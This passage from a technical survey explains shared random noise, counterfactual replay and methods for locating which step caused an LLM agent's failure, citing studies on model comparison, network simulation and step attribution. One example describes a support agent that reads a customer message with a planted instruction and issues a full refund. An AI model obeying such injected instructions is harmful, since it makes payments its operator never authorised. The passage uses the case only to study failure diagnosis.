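But a shared seed can still help with averages. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, compared two versions of a simulated economy with 100 households, one with a universal basic income. The government in each version learned its own tax policy. Sharma ran both versions with each of 22 seeds, and the correlation between the two versions' results was between 0.68 and 0.99 for national income and wealth inequality.

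When the two versions are about equally variable and their outcomes have correlation ρ, Sharma shows that r paired runs estimate the difference about as precisely as r/(1 − ρ) independent runs. The router's correlation with the fixed order is 0.88, so pairing is again equivalent to about eight times as many runs. In one comparison, the basic income lowered the wealth Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, by an estimated 0.039. Analysing the runs as pairs gave a 95% interval for the change of −0.052 to −0.027, while treating the same runs as independent gave −0.097 to 0.018.

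Sharma suggests that learning settles into one of a few patterns of taxation, and that the seed largely determines which one. If so, sharing a seed can make two runs' outcomes similar without giving each event the same noise in both runs. This similarity is enough to estimate an average, but not to give a valid counterfactual for any single run.

Sharing noise can also reduce the amount of grading needed. If both versions write exactly the same reply and the grader is consistent, the difference in score is zero, so finding it doesn't require grading the reply. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) gives a method for finding which replies still need a score for a given report, and notes that the method typically avoids little grading when the versions sample independently.

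### Comparing language models with the same noise

*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) applies common random numbers to comparisons between models. Each model answers the same question, and the models share the Gumbel noise at each token position. Using the same seed for each model is enough here, because each run is a single call that starts at the beginning of the random-number stream. The models also need to share a vocabulary, so that each noise value applies to the same token in every model.

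One study compared Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about college computer science. Estimating the difference in accuracy with an error of about 0.034 took 40% fewer samples with shared noise than with independent noise. The reduction reached 75% for the most similar models in the Llama family, which included compressed copies of one model that store its weights with less precision. Sharing noise gave essentially no reduction for very different models, because their scores were almost uncorrelated even with the same noise.

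Prompt edits often resemble the favourable case, since a small edit may leave most token probabilities nearly unchanged. But the largest savings come from a task where the answer is a single letter. Anyone who can read the token probabilities can then calculate the expected score without sampling, as Benz and colleagues point out for questions with two options. Sampling is harder to avoid for longer outputs. On a set of programming problems, shared noise helped when comparing similar models, such as the 8-billion-parameter Llama and its 8-bit copy, but not other pairs.

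### Why shared noise can change a ranking

The average difference between two scores does not depend on how we pair the runs, but the fraction of pairs that one model wins does. Suppose each model gives either a good or a bad reply, and the probability of a good one is p for the weaker model and p′ for the stronger. With independent noise, the weaker model wins with probability p(1 − p′) and the stronger with probability p′(1 − p). With shared noise and a stable sampler, the weaker model never wins, and the stronger wins with probability p′ − p. The difference between their win probabilities is p′ − p in both cases, but shared noise produces more ties.

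With three or more models, the extra ties can change the ranking. Benz and colleagues give an example with three models and two equally common questions, where a model's win rate is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other two.

| Model | Good replies to question 1 | Good replies to question 2 | Win rate, independent noise | Win rate, shared noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 100% | 15.5% | 5.3% |
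| 2 | 48% | 90% | 15.7% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 50% | 89% | 16.2% | 3.0% |

Model 3 ranks first and model 1 ranks last with independent noise, but model 1 ranks first with shared noise. Both rankings are based on exact probabilities, so collecting more data would not make them agree.

Benz and colleagues suggest that a model's apparent advantage in existing rankings may be due to the randomness of sampling. In this example, though, the two methods disagree because ties earn no credit. If a tie counted as half a win, both would rank the models 1, 3, 2, which is also the order of their average share of good replies. Counting ties this way always makes the methods agree when replies are only good or bad, because wins minus losses then equals the difference in average score. With more than two levels of quality, even wins minus losses can depend on how the noise is shared.

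The two win rates also measure different things. The first is how often people would prefer one chatbot to the other when they use them separately, since the replies then have independent noise. The second applies when both models share the same noise, and for longer replies it may depend on the sampler.

In an experiment with six Llama models and 500 chat questions, with GPT-4o judging the replies, sharing noise changed the ranking only slightly. With independent noise, the full 8-billion-parameter model and its 8-bit copy tied for first place, with win rates of 38.6% and 38.3%. With shared noise, their win rates were 36.7% and 35.6%, and the full model ranked first alone. The other four models kept their places.

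### Sharing tool failures during training

Some training methods compare several attempts at the same task and reinforce the actions in the better ones. An attempt may score well because the agent made good decisions, or because its tools happened to work. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) tested whether agents learn better if all the attempts in a group face the same random failures.

The agent was a 2-billion-parameter model that handled orders and refunds in a simulated office. It made eight attempts at each task, with independent token choices. The random draw behind each tool failure was keyed by the tool, the item it acted on, and how many times the agent had already used that tool on that item. The key left out the wording of the request, so the agent could not get a new draw by rephrasing it. The same draw could still have different consequences, because an earlier action might have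 triggered a rate limit.

When a quarter of eligible tool calls failed, agents trained on shared failures succeeded in 66.8% of the final tests, compared with 61.8% for agents trained on independent failures. The gains for the three training seeds were 4.0, 1.0 and 10.2 percentage points, an average of 5.1 before rounding the success rates.

But the experiment missed the main criterion Sakib had registered, which required success over the course of training, measured from 0 to 1, to improve by at least 0.03 on average and to improve for every seed. The average improvement was 0.037, but one seed had a difference of −0.002. A second experiment, in which the grader marked 10% of correct results as failures, also missed its criterion, with an average improvement of 0.003. The results are encouraging for final performance under tool failures, but three seeds are too few to establish that agents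 generally learn faster this way.

Sharing failures makes the comparison between two attempts more precise. Both attempts come from the same agent, so the covariance of their rewards equals the variance in average reward from one set of failures to another, which cannot be negative. *Cord* (2026), a paper on a different kind of text generator, proves a similar result for randomly chosen decoding settings that share token noise. It also notes that sharing makes no difference under greedy decoding, which has no token noise.

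However, the training update depends on more than the difference between two rewards. In an example from Sakib, an agent chooses between a good and a bad action with equal probability, and the grader rejects 10% of good actions. Sharing the grader's errors across a group of eight attempts lowers the variance of reward differences by 9% but makes the variance of the gradient, which determines the training update, 2.2 times as large.

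A shared error affects the whole group at once. In a group with four good actions, the gradient is 0.25 if the grader works and zero if it rejects all four. Independent errors usually remove only part of the signal. The tool experiment showed a similar loss. The agent learns nothing from a group whose eight attempts all get the same reward, and this happened in more than half of the groups with shared failures, compared with about 13% of the groups with independent failures.

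Independent errors can also give equally good attempts different rewards. In the grader experiment, this happened in 56% of the groups in which every attempt was correct, but never with shared errors. For the real agent, this advantage of sharing seems to have mattered more. At all eight saved stages of training that Sakib examined, sharing lowered the variance of a simple version of the gradient, by 21% to 30% for grader errors and 40% to 63% for tool failures. These stages came from only two training runs, so they are weak evidence about other agents.

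### Replaying a decision with new noise

*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combines shared noise with replay from a saved point in a run. Its agent answers questions by searching, reading passages and checking claims. To measure the value of one decision, the program returns to the moment before it and runs two branches. One repeats the agent's action, and the other takes an alternative. The same model finishes both branches, and the decision's value is the difference between their final scores.

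The branches share their later random draws, which are new and independent of the draw that led to the original action. The branch that repeats this action may therefore end differently from the observed run, although the paper calls the method counterfactual replay. The method estimates how much better the original action is, on average, than an alternative. Reusing the old draw could bias this estimate, because the agent's action is evidence about that draw.

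Replaying every decision would be expensive, so another model first predicts each decision's value, and the program replays a random selection to correct the predictions:

estimate = d + (S/q) × (D − d)

where d is the prediction, q is the probability of replaying the decision, S is 1 if the program replays it and 0 if not, and D is the difference between the branches. Suppose the prediction is 0.1, the chance of a replay is 0.2, and the difference would be 1. The estimate is 4.6 with a replay and 0.1 without one. The average is 0.2 × 4.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 1, as it should be, but individual estimates can be far too large.

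Meng and colleagues trained agents on two sets of questions that require several pieces of evidence. The agents gave a correct answer with complete evidence 56.7% of the time on one set and 36.8% on the other, which was 4.2 and 3.9 percentage points better than a method with the same access to replays but without the correction. The gain built up over many updates and was too small to detect after a single update.

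Sharing the later draws contributed little to this result. When the two branches used independent draws, the score on the second set of questions fell by 0.16 points, much less than the variation between training seeds. Meng and colleagues measured the covariance between branches on development examples before choosing how to share the draws. Developers can measure it on a small batch of paired runs before starting a large comparison.

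## How are tools and an outside environment included?

Operators can save the noise only for steps they run themselves. A search engine, a mobile network and a customer can all affect what a pipeline produces, but none has a seed the operator can store. If an edited prompt leads a model to send a different request, we need to know how the outside system would have responded at that moment.

Some test environments avoid the problem. *ReplayRCA* (2026), which studies how to diagnose agent failures, uses deterministic tools that keep their state as plain data. Once the program has repeated the recorded actions up to some point, a new action has only one possible result. For most real systems, we have to infer the noise from what the system did, and Farzaneh and colleagues work through a full example.

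### From an edited prompt to a new report

In their mobile-network pipeline, the operator writes a prompt X in plain language, for example asking the network to serve eight devices for ten seconds. A language model turns the prompt into an action A, which is a configuration in a fixed format. The network carries it out and returns feedback Z, a series of measurements of speed and delay. The model then writes a report Y. The SCM has three equations:

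A = f_A(X, U_A)

Z = f_Z(A, U_Z)

Y = f_Y(X, A, Z, U_Y)

The prompt does not appear in the equation for Z, so a new prompt can affect the network only by changing the configuration. U_A and U_Y are the Gumbel noise of the two model calls, which the program saves. U_Z is everything else that affected the network, such as radio conditions and when data arrived, and nobody records it. The function f_Z is also unknown, so a simulator replaces it. The equation for the network is therefore an approximation, while the equations for the model calls describe exactly what the program does.

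A counterfactual report takes five steps:

1. The operator edits the prompt.
2. The program retrieves the saved noise of the two model calls and infers U_Z from the recorded action and feedback.
3. It repeats the first model call with the edited prompt and the saved noise, which gives a new action.
4. It runs the simulator with the new action and the inferred noise, which gives new feedback.
5. It repeats the second model call with the edited prompt, the new action, the new feedback and the saved noise.

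The operator can skip step 4 if the edited prompt leads to the same configuration as before, because a step with an unchanged input keeps its recorded output.

### Inferring the network's noise

Bayes' rule would give the probability of each value of U_Z if we could calculate how likely that value was to produce the recorded feedback. A simulator does not provide this likelihood, but it can produce any number of examples.

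Suppose radio conditions are poor in 30% of simulated runs. With a certain configuration, long delays occur in 80% of the runs with poor conditions and 20% of the others. Out of 1,000 simulated runs, 240 have long delays in poor conditions and 140 have long delays in good conditions. If the real run had long delays, the probability that conditions were poor is 240/380, or 63%.

We cannot count like this when the feedback is a long series of measurements that never repeats exactly. Neural posterior estimation replaces the counting with a neural network. Farzaneh and colleagues draw values of the noise, choose configurations at random, and run the simulator on each pair. They then train the neural network q to give a high probability to the noise that produced each result, by minimizing

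loss = −(1/N) Σⱼ log q(Uⱼ | Aⱼ, Zⱼ)

where N is the number of simulated examples. After training, the network takes the action and feedback from a real run and returns a distribution over the noise, and the program draws a value from it. Another draw can lead to different feedback and a different report, so the result is a distribution over reports even though the noise of both model calls is known exactly.

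The method allows U_Z to be either a random seed or a set of variables that describe the conditions. Variables seem more workable, because a good random number generator turns similar seeds into unrelated sequences, so a neural network could learn little from the seed.

### A test on a simulated 5G network

The researchers simulated the "real" network in the test using ns-3, an open-source network simulator, with one base station and several devices at random positions. For f_Z, they used a simpler version that averaged out rapid changes in signal strength and left out small variations in queueing delay.

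GPT-4 wrote 300 prompts and an edited version of each. The edits changed the number of devices, each device's data rate, the session length, or the rule for sharing capacity between devices. Llama 3 8B-Instruct wrote the configurations and reports. The researchers found the true counterfactual by rerunning the detailed network with the edited prompt and the original seed.

They compared the counterfactual method with two baselines that ignore the recorded run. One is a fresh run of the detailed network with the edited prompt, and the other is a fresh run of the simpler simulator. The table gives the average errors over 100 test cases.

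| Error in | Counterfactual method | Fresh run, detailed network | Fresh run, simpler simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput (data speed) | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Delay | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Share of time above 5 Mbps | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Share of time above 15 ms delay | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.26 |

The counterfactual method had lower errors than a fresh run of the detailed network, although it used only the simpler simulator. Evidence about the conditions in the recorded run reduced error more than a more accurate model of the network did.

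A single fresh run is a weak baseline, however, because its own random variation adds to the error. If the variation followed a normal distribution, predicting the average of many fresh runs would divide the error by √2, giving about 0.20 for throughput and 0.37 for delay. The counterfactual method would still be clearly more accurate on throughput but only slightly more accurate on delay, unless it also averaged several predictions.

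GPT-4 also judged which report was closest to the true one. It chose the counterfactual report in 92% of cases and the report from the detailed network's fresh run in the other 8%. This is weaker evidence than the measured errors, because the published judge prompt always puts the counterfactual report first and language-model judges can favour a report based on its position. The version Farzaneh and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML also covers drone navigation.

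The researchers tested four versions of the simulator to see how much its quality matters. The crudest calculated signal strength from distance alone. The next added the slow variation that obstacles cause, the third added rapid fluctuations, and the best had the same dynamics as the detailed network. Errors fell with each improvement, and the early improvements reduced them most. Some error remained even with the best version because the program still had to estimate the noise, so an operator with a perfect simulator would still not know exactly what the network would have done.

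### What a set of reports guarantees

Each draw of the noise can give a different report, so Farzaneh and colleagues give the operator a set of reports with a statistical guarantee. They use conformal prediction, which measures errors on past cases to set limits on errors in new ones. *What If We Had Used a Different App?* (Hou, Cai and colleagues, 2024) had already used conformal prediction to put error bars on counterfactual network measurements, but in a system with no language model between the operator and the network.

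The program generates reports one at a time. It adds a report to the set if the model gives it a high enough likelihood and its wording differs enough from the reports already there. It stops when the most likely report in the set passes another threshold.

The researchers choose the three thresholds using 150 calibration cases for which they have the true counterfactual report. The set fails in a case if it contains no report that a language-model judge accepts as a correct description of the true outcome. They count the failures for each combination of thresholds and apply a binomial test. For example, suppose they tolerate a 10% failure rate. If the true rate were 10%, the chance of eight or fewer failures in 150 cases would be about 3%, and the chance of nine or fewer about 6%, so at the 5% level a combination passes if it has at most eight failures. The test becomes stricter when they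 try many combinations, and if none passes, the method returns no set.

The guarantee is

P(R ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

where R is the failure rate on new cases, ε is the rate the operator will tolerate, and δ is the allowed chance that the calibration cases lead to thresholds that are too lenient. R is an average over all kinds of cases. The sets could fail much more often when the edit adds devices, for example, if they fail less often for other edits. Nor does the guarantee show which report in the set is the right one.

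The guarantee depends on three assumptions: new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, the reports treated as true in calibration are true, and the judge's standard is acceptable. It still holds if the simulator or the noise estimate is poor, but the program then has to generate more reports or return nothing.

In the tests, the failure rate stayed close to whatever limit the researchers set. Their experiments on simulator quality and the number of calibration cases used a limit of 0.5, which allows half of the sets to contain no acceptable report. An operator would usually want a much lower limit, which may require larger sets.

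### What would count as the truth?

The same-seed reruns that served as the truth may not have reused the same random numbers for every event. According to the *Random Variables* chapter of its manual, the simulator ns-3 gives each source of randomness its own stream of random numbers, in the order the program first uses the sources. Changing the configuration can change this order and so give a source a different stream. In the manual's example, switching routing protocols also changes how the devices move. Adding a device or changing the rule for sharing capacity could have a similar effect. Users can prevent this by giving each source a fixed stream number, which works like an event key.

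The test results suggest that much of the noise did carry over to the reruns. Inferring noise from the recorded feedback cut the simpler simulator's throughput error by more than half, which could hardly have happened if the reruns had shared no noise with the recorded runs.

A live network has no seed, and nobody can recreate its past radio conditions. The true counterfactual reports needed for calibration would therefore have to come from an emulator, and the guarantee would apply to what the emulator would have produced. Suppose that in a fraction d of cases, the judge would accept different reports if it compared them with what the real network would have done. The failure rate for the real network could then be as high as ε + d, and no experiment can measure d.

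*The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (Laudy, 2026) separates the parts of such a simulation that we can test with data from those we cannot. We can compare the simulator's predictions for the action taken with what happened, and we can use a randomized trial to check its average predictions for other actions. But the coupling between the outcomes of different actions remains an assumption.

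A simulator that is accurate for one action may be inaccurate for another, and Laudy warns that this can go unnoticed. The risk is greatest when the new action is unlike anything in the data. One check is to simulate two conditions that are known to have the same results. If the simulator is more accurate for one than for the other, its accuracy does not carry over reliably between conditions.

*CausalSim* (Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues, 2022) shows how much we can verify on a real network, using algorithms that choose the picture quality for each few seconds of a streamed video. Developers often test a new algorithm by replaying network speeds recorded with an old one, but those speeds depend partly on the old algorithm. A connection takes time to reach full speed, so an algorithm that downloads less data may record lower speeds on the same line. Reusing a tool's logged response when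 the pipeline sends a different request is the same mistake.

Their method, CausalSim, infers the underlying conditions, such as the capacity of the connection, and assumes that the algorithm does not affect them. It learns from a trial that assigned algorithms to viewers at random, so the distribution of conditions was the same for every algorithm. Alomar and colleagues note that a single simulated session generally cannot be checked against real data, so they checked distributions. On more than ten months of real data, CausalSim's error in predicting how often videos stalled was at most 28%, compared with 49% to 68% for a simulator that replayed the recorded speeds.

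The CausalSim paper then used its simulator to improve an algorithm and tested the result on real viewers. The improved algorithm's stall rate was 0.7 times that of a rival algorithm, whereas the replay simulator had predicted 1.34 times. This is strong evidence that CausalSim predicts averages well.

### Learning how outcomes change

In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) train a model to predict the counterfactual outcome directly. An ordinary world model predicts what will happen next from the current state and an action. Hidden background factors may differ between its predictions for two actions, as *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) points out. A counterfactual world model also receives the actual outcome, and predicts what another action would have led to under the same noise.

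In one experiment by Kim and colleagues, an agent chooses a number and the environment adds random noise to it. If the agent chose 3 and the result was 7.5, the noise was 4.5, so choosing 5 would have given 9.5. An ordinary world model has to learn the distribution of the noise, but a counterfactual one only has to learn to add the difference between the two choices to the observed result. As the noise increased, the counterfactual model became easier to train than the ordinary one.

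A simulator can provide training pairs in which two actions share the same noise. Without such pairs, the researchers train an ordinary diffusion model, which generates the next image of a scene from random noise. They run it backwards to find the noise that corresponds to the observed image, then forwards with a different action. They tried this on Chrome's dinosaur game, where the player must avoid randomly generated obstacles. The counterfactual model mostly kept the obstacles from the real image. Its pixel error in that part of the picture was 2.34, compared with 9.57 for the ordinary model.

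The purpose is to train agents. The method compares the score that followed the agent's action with the scores that other actions would have had under the same conditions, which removes much of the luck. Kim and colleagues prove that the training update is unbiased, meaning correct on average, under these conditions:

- The environment's noise is independent from step to step and independent of the agent's own random choices, and its distribution does not depend on how the agent behaves.
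- The model gives the exact counterfactual distribution for some SCM that has the environment's true transition probabilities.
- The agent makes new random choices in the alternative versions.

As in Meng and colleagues' replays, the agent's choices are redrawn because reusing the draw behind its action could bias the update. Farzaneh and colleagues instead reuse the saved noise of their model calls.

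Any structural causal model (SCM) with the right transition probabilities gives the right training update on average, even if it is not the true SCM. Successful training is therefore not evidence that the SCM's counterfactuals are right about any single run. If the transition probabilities are inexact, the bias in each comparison is at most the SCM's average error in predicting an alternative's expected score, multiplied by a limit on how strongly one action can affect the update.

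In the dinosaur game, agents trained with the counterfactual model hit 3.8% of obstacles on average, compared with 7.9% for agents trained with the ordinary model. The second group's rate had a standard deviation of 14.1 percentage points across 15 training runs, so one or two failed runs may explain most of the gap.

An outcome does not always reveal the noise. For example, if the agent declined a gamble, the outcome does not show how the gamble would have turned out. The proof allows for hidden noise of this kind, but not for hidden conditions that last over several steps. If a website is overloaded for an hour, a call that follows a failed call is more likely to fail too, so the noise is not independent from step to step. Kim and colleagues leave this case to future work, although it is common in pipelines that call the same service repeatedly.

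### Payments, web pages and people

Some tools have effects that nobody can undo. Suppose an edited prompt would have led a support pipeline to refund a customer. An operator can repeat the model call with the saved noise and see that the model would have requested the refund, without sending any money. If the payment service accepts nearly every valid request, the operator can reasonably assume it would have accepted this one. If the service often fails, the operator needs a simulator or has to report a range of possible outcomes.

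Web pages change over time, so rerunning a pipeline with live searches mixes the effect of editing the prompt with the effect of changes to the pages. Saved pages solve this for requests that the original run made, but an edited prompt may lead to a search that nobody recorded. A copy of the whole search index from the date of the original run could supply the missing results, if the pipeline's own actions would not have changed them. That assumption is reasonable for an encyclopedia article, but not for a ticket site where the pipeline might have bought the last seat.

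A customer cannot go through the same step twice, but a language model can simulate the customer. Laudy cites a large study in which such simulations predicted individuals' responses with an accuracy of about 0.75. Accuracy can only be measured against replies that people actually gave, so this figure does not show how well a simulator predicts what the same customer would have said to a different message.

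## Which step caused a failure when every later step is sampled again?

In the questions so far, we knew which change to consider, such as an edited prompt. After a failure, operators often have only a log and want to know which step to change. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) gives the example of a support agent that reads a customer's message containing a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to give the refund, issues it and writes a confirmation. The call that issues the refund does the damage, but it only carries out the decision made one step earlier.

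Language models that read a log and name the faulty step are often wrong. Shah reports that the best accuracy on one collection of failed runs with labelled causes was about 14%. Several groups therefore change a step, run the agent again and look at the outcome. But the agent usually samples all the later steps again, so most of these methods measure how often runs with the changed step succeed, rather than whether the original run would have succeeded with that change.

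### Redrawing one step at a time

Shah's method tests each step of a failed run in turn:

1. The program keeps every action before that step as recorded.
2. The model chooses the step's action again, from the same state and with new noise.
3. The agent continues to the end, choosing every later action afresh.
4. The program repeats this many times and counts how many runs end badly.

The step's effect is the difference between this proportion and the outcome of the observed run. The model and its prompt stay the same, so the effect measures how much the outcome depends on the random draw at that step and everything after it.

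Suppose the router pipeline, with its original instruction, answered from memory and was wrong. Suppose also that its first call wrote a greeting, which neither of the other calls reads.

| Step redrawn | Steps sampled again | Runs that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting | Greeting, router, answer | 66% |
| Router | Router, answer | 66% |
| Answer | Answer | 30% |

Resampling the greeting fixes the run as often as resampling the router does, even though the greeting had nothing to do with the failure. This is because resampling the greeting also resamples the routing choice and the answer, so the 66% is the pipeline's ordinary success rate. Shah points out this problem and concludes that the size of an effect cannot show where the cause is.

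The problem would not arise if the operator had saved the run's noise under event keys. A new greeting would leave the inputs and noise of both later calls unchanged, and the run would fail again. We could also ask whether this run would have succeeded if the router had searched. Given that the answer from memory was wrong, the probability is between 86% and 100%, depending on the sampler. Shah's method can provide figures like the 90% success rate of a fresh answer after a search. Shah notes that isolating a step's own effect would require shared noise across the branches, and leaves that for later work.

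### The last step that can still rescue the run

Shah's point-of-commitment rule places the cause at the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. After that step, choosing again no longer prevents the failure. In the router example, the rule selects the answering call. It correctly excludes the greeting, but it also excludes the router, whose choice of memory had already cut the chance of success from 66% to 30%.

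The step selected can also depend on how many runs we make. Suppose we add a final check that corrects a wrong answer 5% of the time, and that it missed the error in the observed run. Redrawing only the check would rescue 5% of runs. Shah computes the interval for each effect with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the recorded outcomes. With the usual percentile version, the 95% interval excludes zero only if there are at least four rescues. With 20 runs per step, redrawing the check produces that many less than 2% of the time, so the rule usually selects the answering call. With 200 runs, it does so 99% of the time, and the rule selects the check.

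Collecting more data moves the supposed cause towards later steps, because many sampled steps have some small chance of rescuing the run. More data would normally bring an estimate closer to a fixed value. We could prevent the shift towards later steps by setting a minimum effect in advance, such as rescuing at least 10% of runs.

### Measuring the chance of success after each step

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) set such a limit in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. They also avoid blaming irrelevant early steps by comparing the agent's chance of success just before and just after each step. In the router example, the chance starts at 66% and stays there after the greeting. It falls to 30% when the router chooses memory and to zero when the answer is wrong. The drops are 0, 36 and 30 points. In any failed run, the drops add up to the chance of success at the start.

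Shen and colleagues measured these drops for an agent that fixes reported bugs in real software. They used tasks from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark that the agent had solved in two to six of eight attempts. For each failed run, they restored the files to their state at many points in the run and let the agent continue from each one. They discarded runs whose recorded outputs they could not reproduce, about a quarter of the total. They ran an average of 331 continuations for each of the 47 remaining failed runs.

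In 17 of the 47 runs, a single step accounted for at least half of the drop in the chance of success. In the other 30, the drop was spread over several steps. The largest single-step drop typically came a little more than a quarter of the way through the run. In 35 runs, it came at or before the agent's first edit to the code, often when the agent had read something harmless and settled on a wrong diagnosis.

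Four language models read the same logs and marked what they thought was the first mistake. At 66% of the 162 steps they marked, the measured chance of success did not fall. The experiment may have missed small effects at some of those steps, because with 16 continuations on each side, the standard error of a drop can reach 18 percentage points.

In simulations based on the measured results, even the full procedure found the step with the largest drop only 28% of the time, and came within three steps 47% of the time. Shen and colleagues have more confidence in what they call the point of no return, after which the chance of success stays below 15%, with a stated error rate. A final check that rescues 5% of runs would not move this point, however many continuations they sampled.

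The results can help decide when to restart. At the points where the measurements favoured a restart, new attempts succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 26% for continuing. But the results come from one agent with a limit of 100 steps, and a continuation gets only the steps that remain. When Shen and colleagues gave continuations the full 100 steps in ten of the runs, the largest drop moved by more than three steps in four of them.

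### Sharing the blame between two steps

Some runs fail only if two steps both go wrong. One of Shah's tests uses an artificial model of this case, in which each of the two steps goes wrong with probability 0.3 when sampled again.

| Steps kept as recorded | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.09 |
| First only | 0.30 |
| Second only | 0.30 |
| Both | 1 |

Redrawing either step while keeping the other lowers the probability of failure by 0.7. These two effects add up to 1.4, but redrawing both steps lowers the probability by only 0.91. Shen and colleagues' drops add up to 0.91, but they assign 0.21 to the first step and 0.70 to the second, even though the two steps have the same role.

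The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages each step's effect over the orders in which we could hold the steps fixed. Holding the first step fixed raises the probability of failure by 0.21 if the second is still random, and by 0.70 if the second is already fixed. The first step therefore gets the average, 0.455, and the second step also gets 0.455. A third step that makes no difference gets zero. Shah's program estimated 0.44, 0.45 and about 0 for the three steps.

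A run with n steps has 2ⁿ combinations of fixed and redrawn steps, so the program samples random orders of the steps and also uses each order in reverse. It estimates the probabilities again for each order because reusing earlier estimates would make the confidence intervals too narrow.

The Shapley value can put too much blame on a step that only carries out another step's decision. In the refund example, suppose the agent decides to give the refund 30% of the time and the tool call always follows the decision. If we keep the recorded tool call, the run fails whatever the agent decides. The decision and the call therefore get 0.35 each, so the call gets half the blame, which is the kind of mistake Shah wanted to avoid.

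The three measures also disagree about the failed run of the router pipeline without the final check.

| Measure | Greeting | Router | Answering call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of redrawing the step and all later ones | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| Drop in the chance of success | 0 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Shapley value | 0 | 0.18 | 0.48 |

These values are exact, so more runs would not make them agree. The drop measures how much the agent's chance of success fell at each step, so it is the most useful of the three for deciding when to restart.

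Shah validated the method only on artificial models with known causes. These tests show that the program calculates what it is meant to, but not that its answers help people fix real agents. Pakhomov and Nijkamp add that Shah gives no figure for how often a replay repeats the recorded actions.

### Comparing a repair with a placebo

*ReplayRCA* tests whether a language model can diagnose a failure well enough to repair it. The model sees the whole failed run, chooses one step and proposes a different action for it. The program restores the state before that step and carries out the new action, and the original agent then continues by itself. As a placebo, the program also restores the same state and repeats the agent's original action. It runs five continuations of each kind:

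score = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

The placebo, which repeats the original action, is necessary because the later steps are sampled with new noise. With the original noise, it would reproduce the failure every time.

The test uses 62 failures of agents doing office work for a simulated online shop. The agents had failed each task in at least two of three attempts, counting the first. They also succeeded in at most one of five continuations from their first irreversible action, such as a refund or an email. The average success rate in those continuations was 3.5%. But when the program restarted the runs at random steps and repeated the original action, 27.7% succeeded. An agent well into a run may have got past some of the difficulties. The five-continuation filter is also rough, and would let through 53% of runs with a true success rate of 30%.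 Without a placebo at the same step, a model could get a good score just for having the agent try again.

In one run, the agent had to send a customer an email about compensation and left out something required. Nine of the 13 models tested proposed a new email at step 43. For seven of them, all five continuations succeeded, compared with one of five for the placebo, so they scored 80 points. Two other models had the agent look up an order at step 34 and scored 60. Another model changed the amount of a refund at step 42. None of its continuations succeeded, but three of the five placebo runs did, so it scored −60.

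Steps 34 and 43 were both good places to intervene, so a high score does not identify a single original cause. *ReplayRCA* makes the same point with the example of an agent that skips a policy document at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either making the agent read the document or correcting the refund might repair the run.

Grok 4.7 had the highest average score, 51.3 points, but no difference between two models was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Each average compares success rates over many new continuations, so it measures how often a repair helps, not whether a particular run would have succeeded with its original noise.

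Scoring by replay also removes the shortcut of always blaming the last step. According to *ReplayRCA*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* that this shortcut is correct 67% to 96% of the time on existing collections of labelled failures. Their own labelling rule shows one way this can happen. They label the first database change after which the correct actions can no longer produce the right result. If the agent made no such change but left something undone, they label the point where it gave up, which is usually near the end.

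When *ReplayRCA* required GPT-6.1 Sol to intervene at the last step, the model's score fell from 45.2 to 28.1, a drop of 17.1 points (95% interval: 6 to 28). The score stayed well above zero because some failures needed only one more action at the end. For 13 of the 62 failures, the last step was also the one models chose most often.

### When one success is enough

Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) use a looser test in *CausalFlow*. A language model proposes three small corrections to a step, and the program works out what would have followed from each. If any of the three leads to success, the step counts as responsible. Across maths, programming and web-search tasks, the method repaired 42.7% of 1,299 failures.

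If every step after the corrected one is deterministic, one success shows that this run would have succeeded with the correction. This is the case on the programming tasks, where the program runs the corrected code deterministically. If the agent samples its later steps again, one success shows only that success was possible. In the router example, suppose we replaced the greeting three times and reran the rest each time. There is a 96% chance that at least one of the three runs would succeed, and the greeting would then count as responsible. A placebo would reveal this mistake, but the method does not use one.

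For the web-search tasks, a language model predicts whether the corrected run would have succeeded. Bonagiri and colleagues checked 30 repairs from each of two sets of tasks by hand and found that 9% and 14% of the predicted successes were wrong. The model that proposes corrections is also given the right answer and told not to use it directly. Hiding the answer reduced performance by 21 percentage points on one set of web-search tasks and 6 on the other, but made almost no difference on the maths tasks. Some of the web-search repairs may therefore reflect the model's access to the answer rather than a fault in the step.

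### Starting from a successful run

A different approach is to cause the failure on purpose. In *Who&When Pro*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) replay the beginning of a successful run exactly, insert one error and let the agent continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), they keep the result only if the run now fails, and label the inserted error as the cause. They made 12,326 failed runs this way. The exact replay matters because an agent that started again might act differently even before the error was inserted.

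Adding an error to a successful run comes closer than most methods to answering a question about one run, because we know that the run succeeded without the error. We want to know whether it would have failed with the error and its original noise, and a single failure does not settle this if the later steps have new noise. If we change the greeting in a successful run of the router pipeline and sample the later steps again, the new run fails 34% of the time, and we would blame the greeting. Errors designed to do harm should produce fewer false labels than a changed greeting, but keeping the original action and sampling the later steps several times would show how often runs fail by chance. A failure may also have more than one reasonable explanation, and *DeFA* (2026) notes that some of these runs have several acceptable answers.

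### Which sentences change the answer?

The same problem arises within a single call when a model reasons at length before answering. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied 20 solutions to difficult maths problems, averaging 144 sentences each. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 in which the model replaced it with a new one, then compared the final answers.

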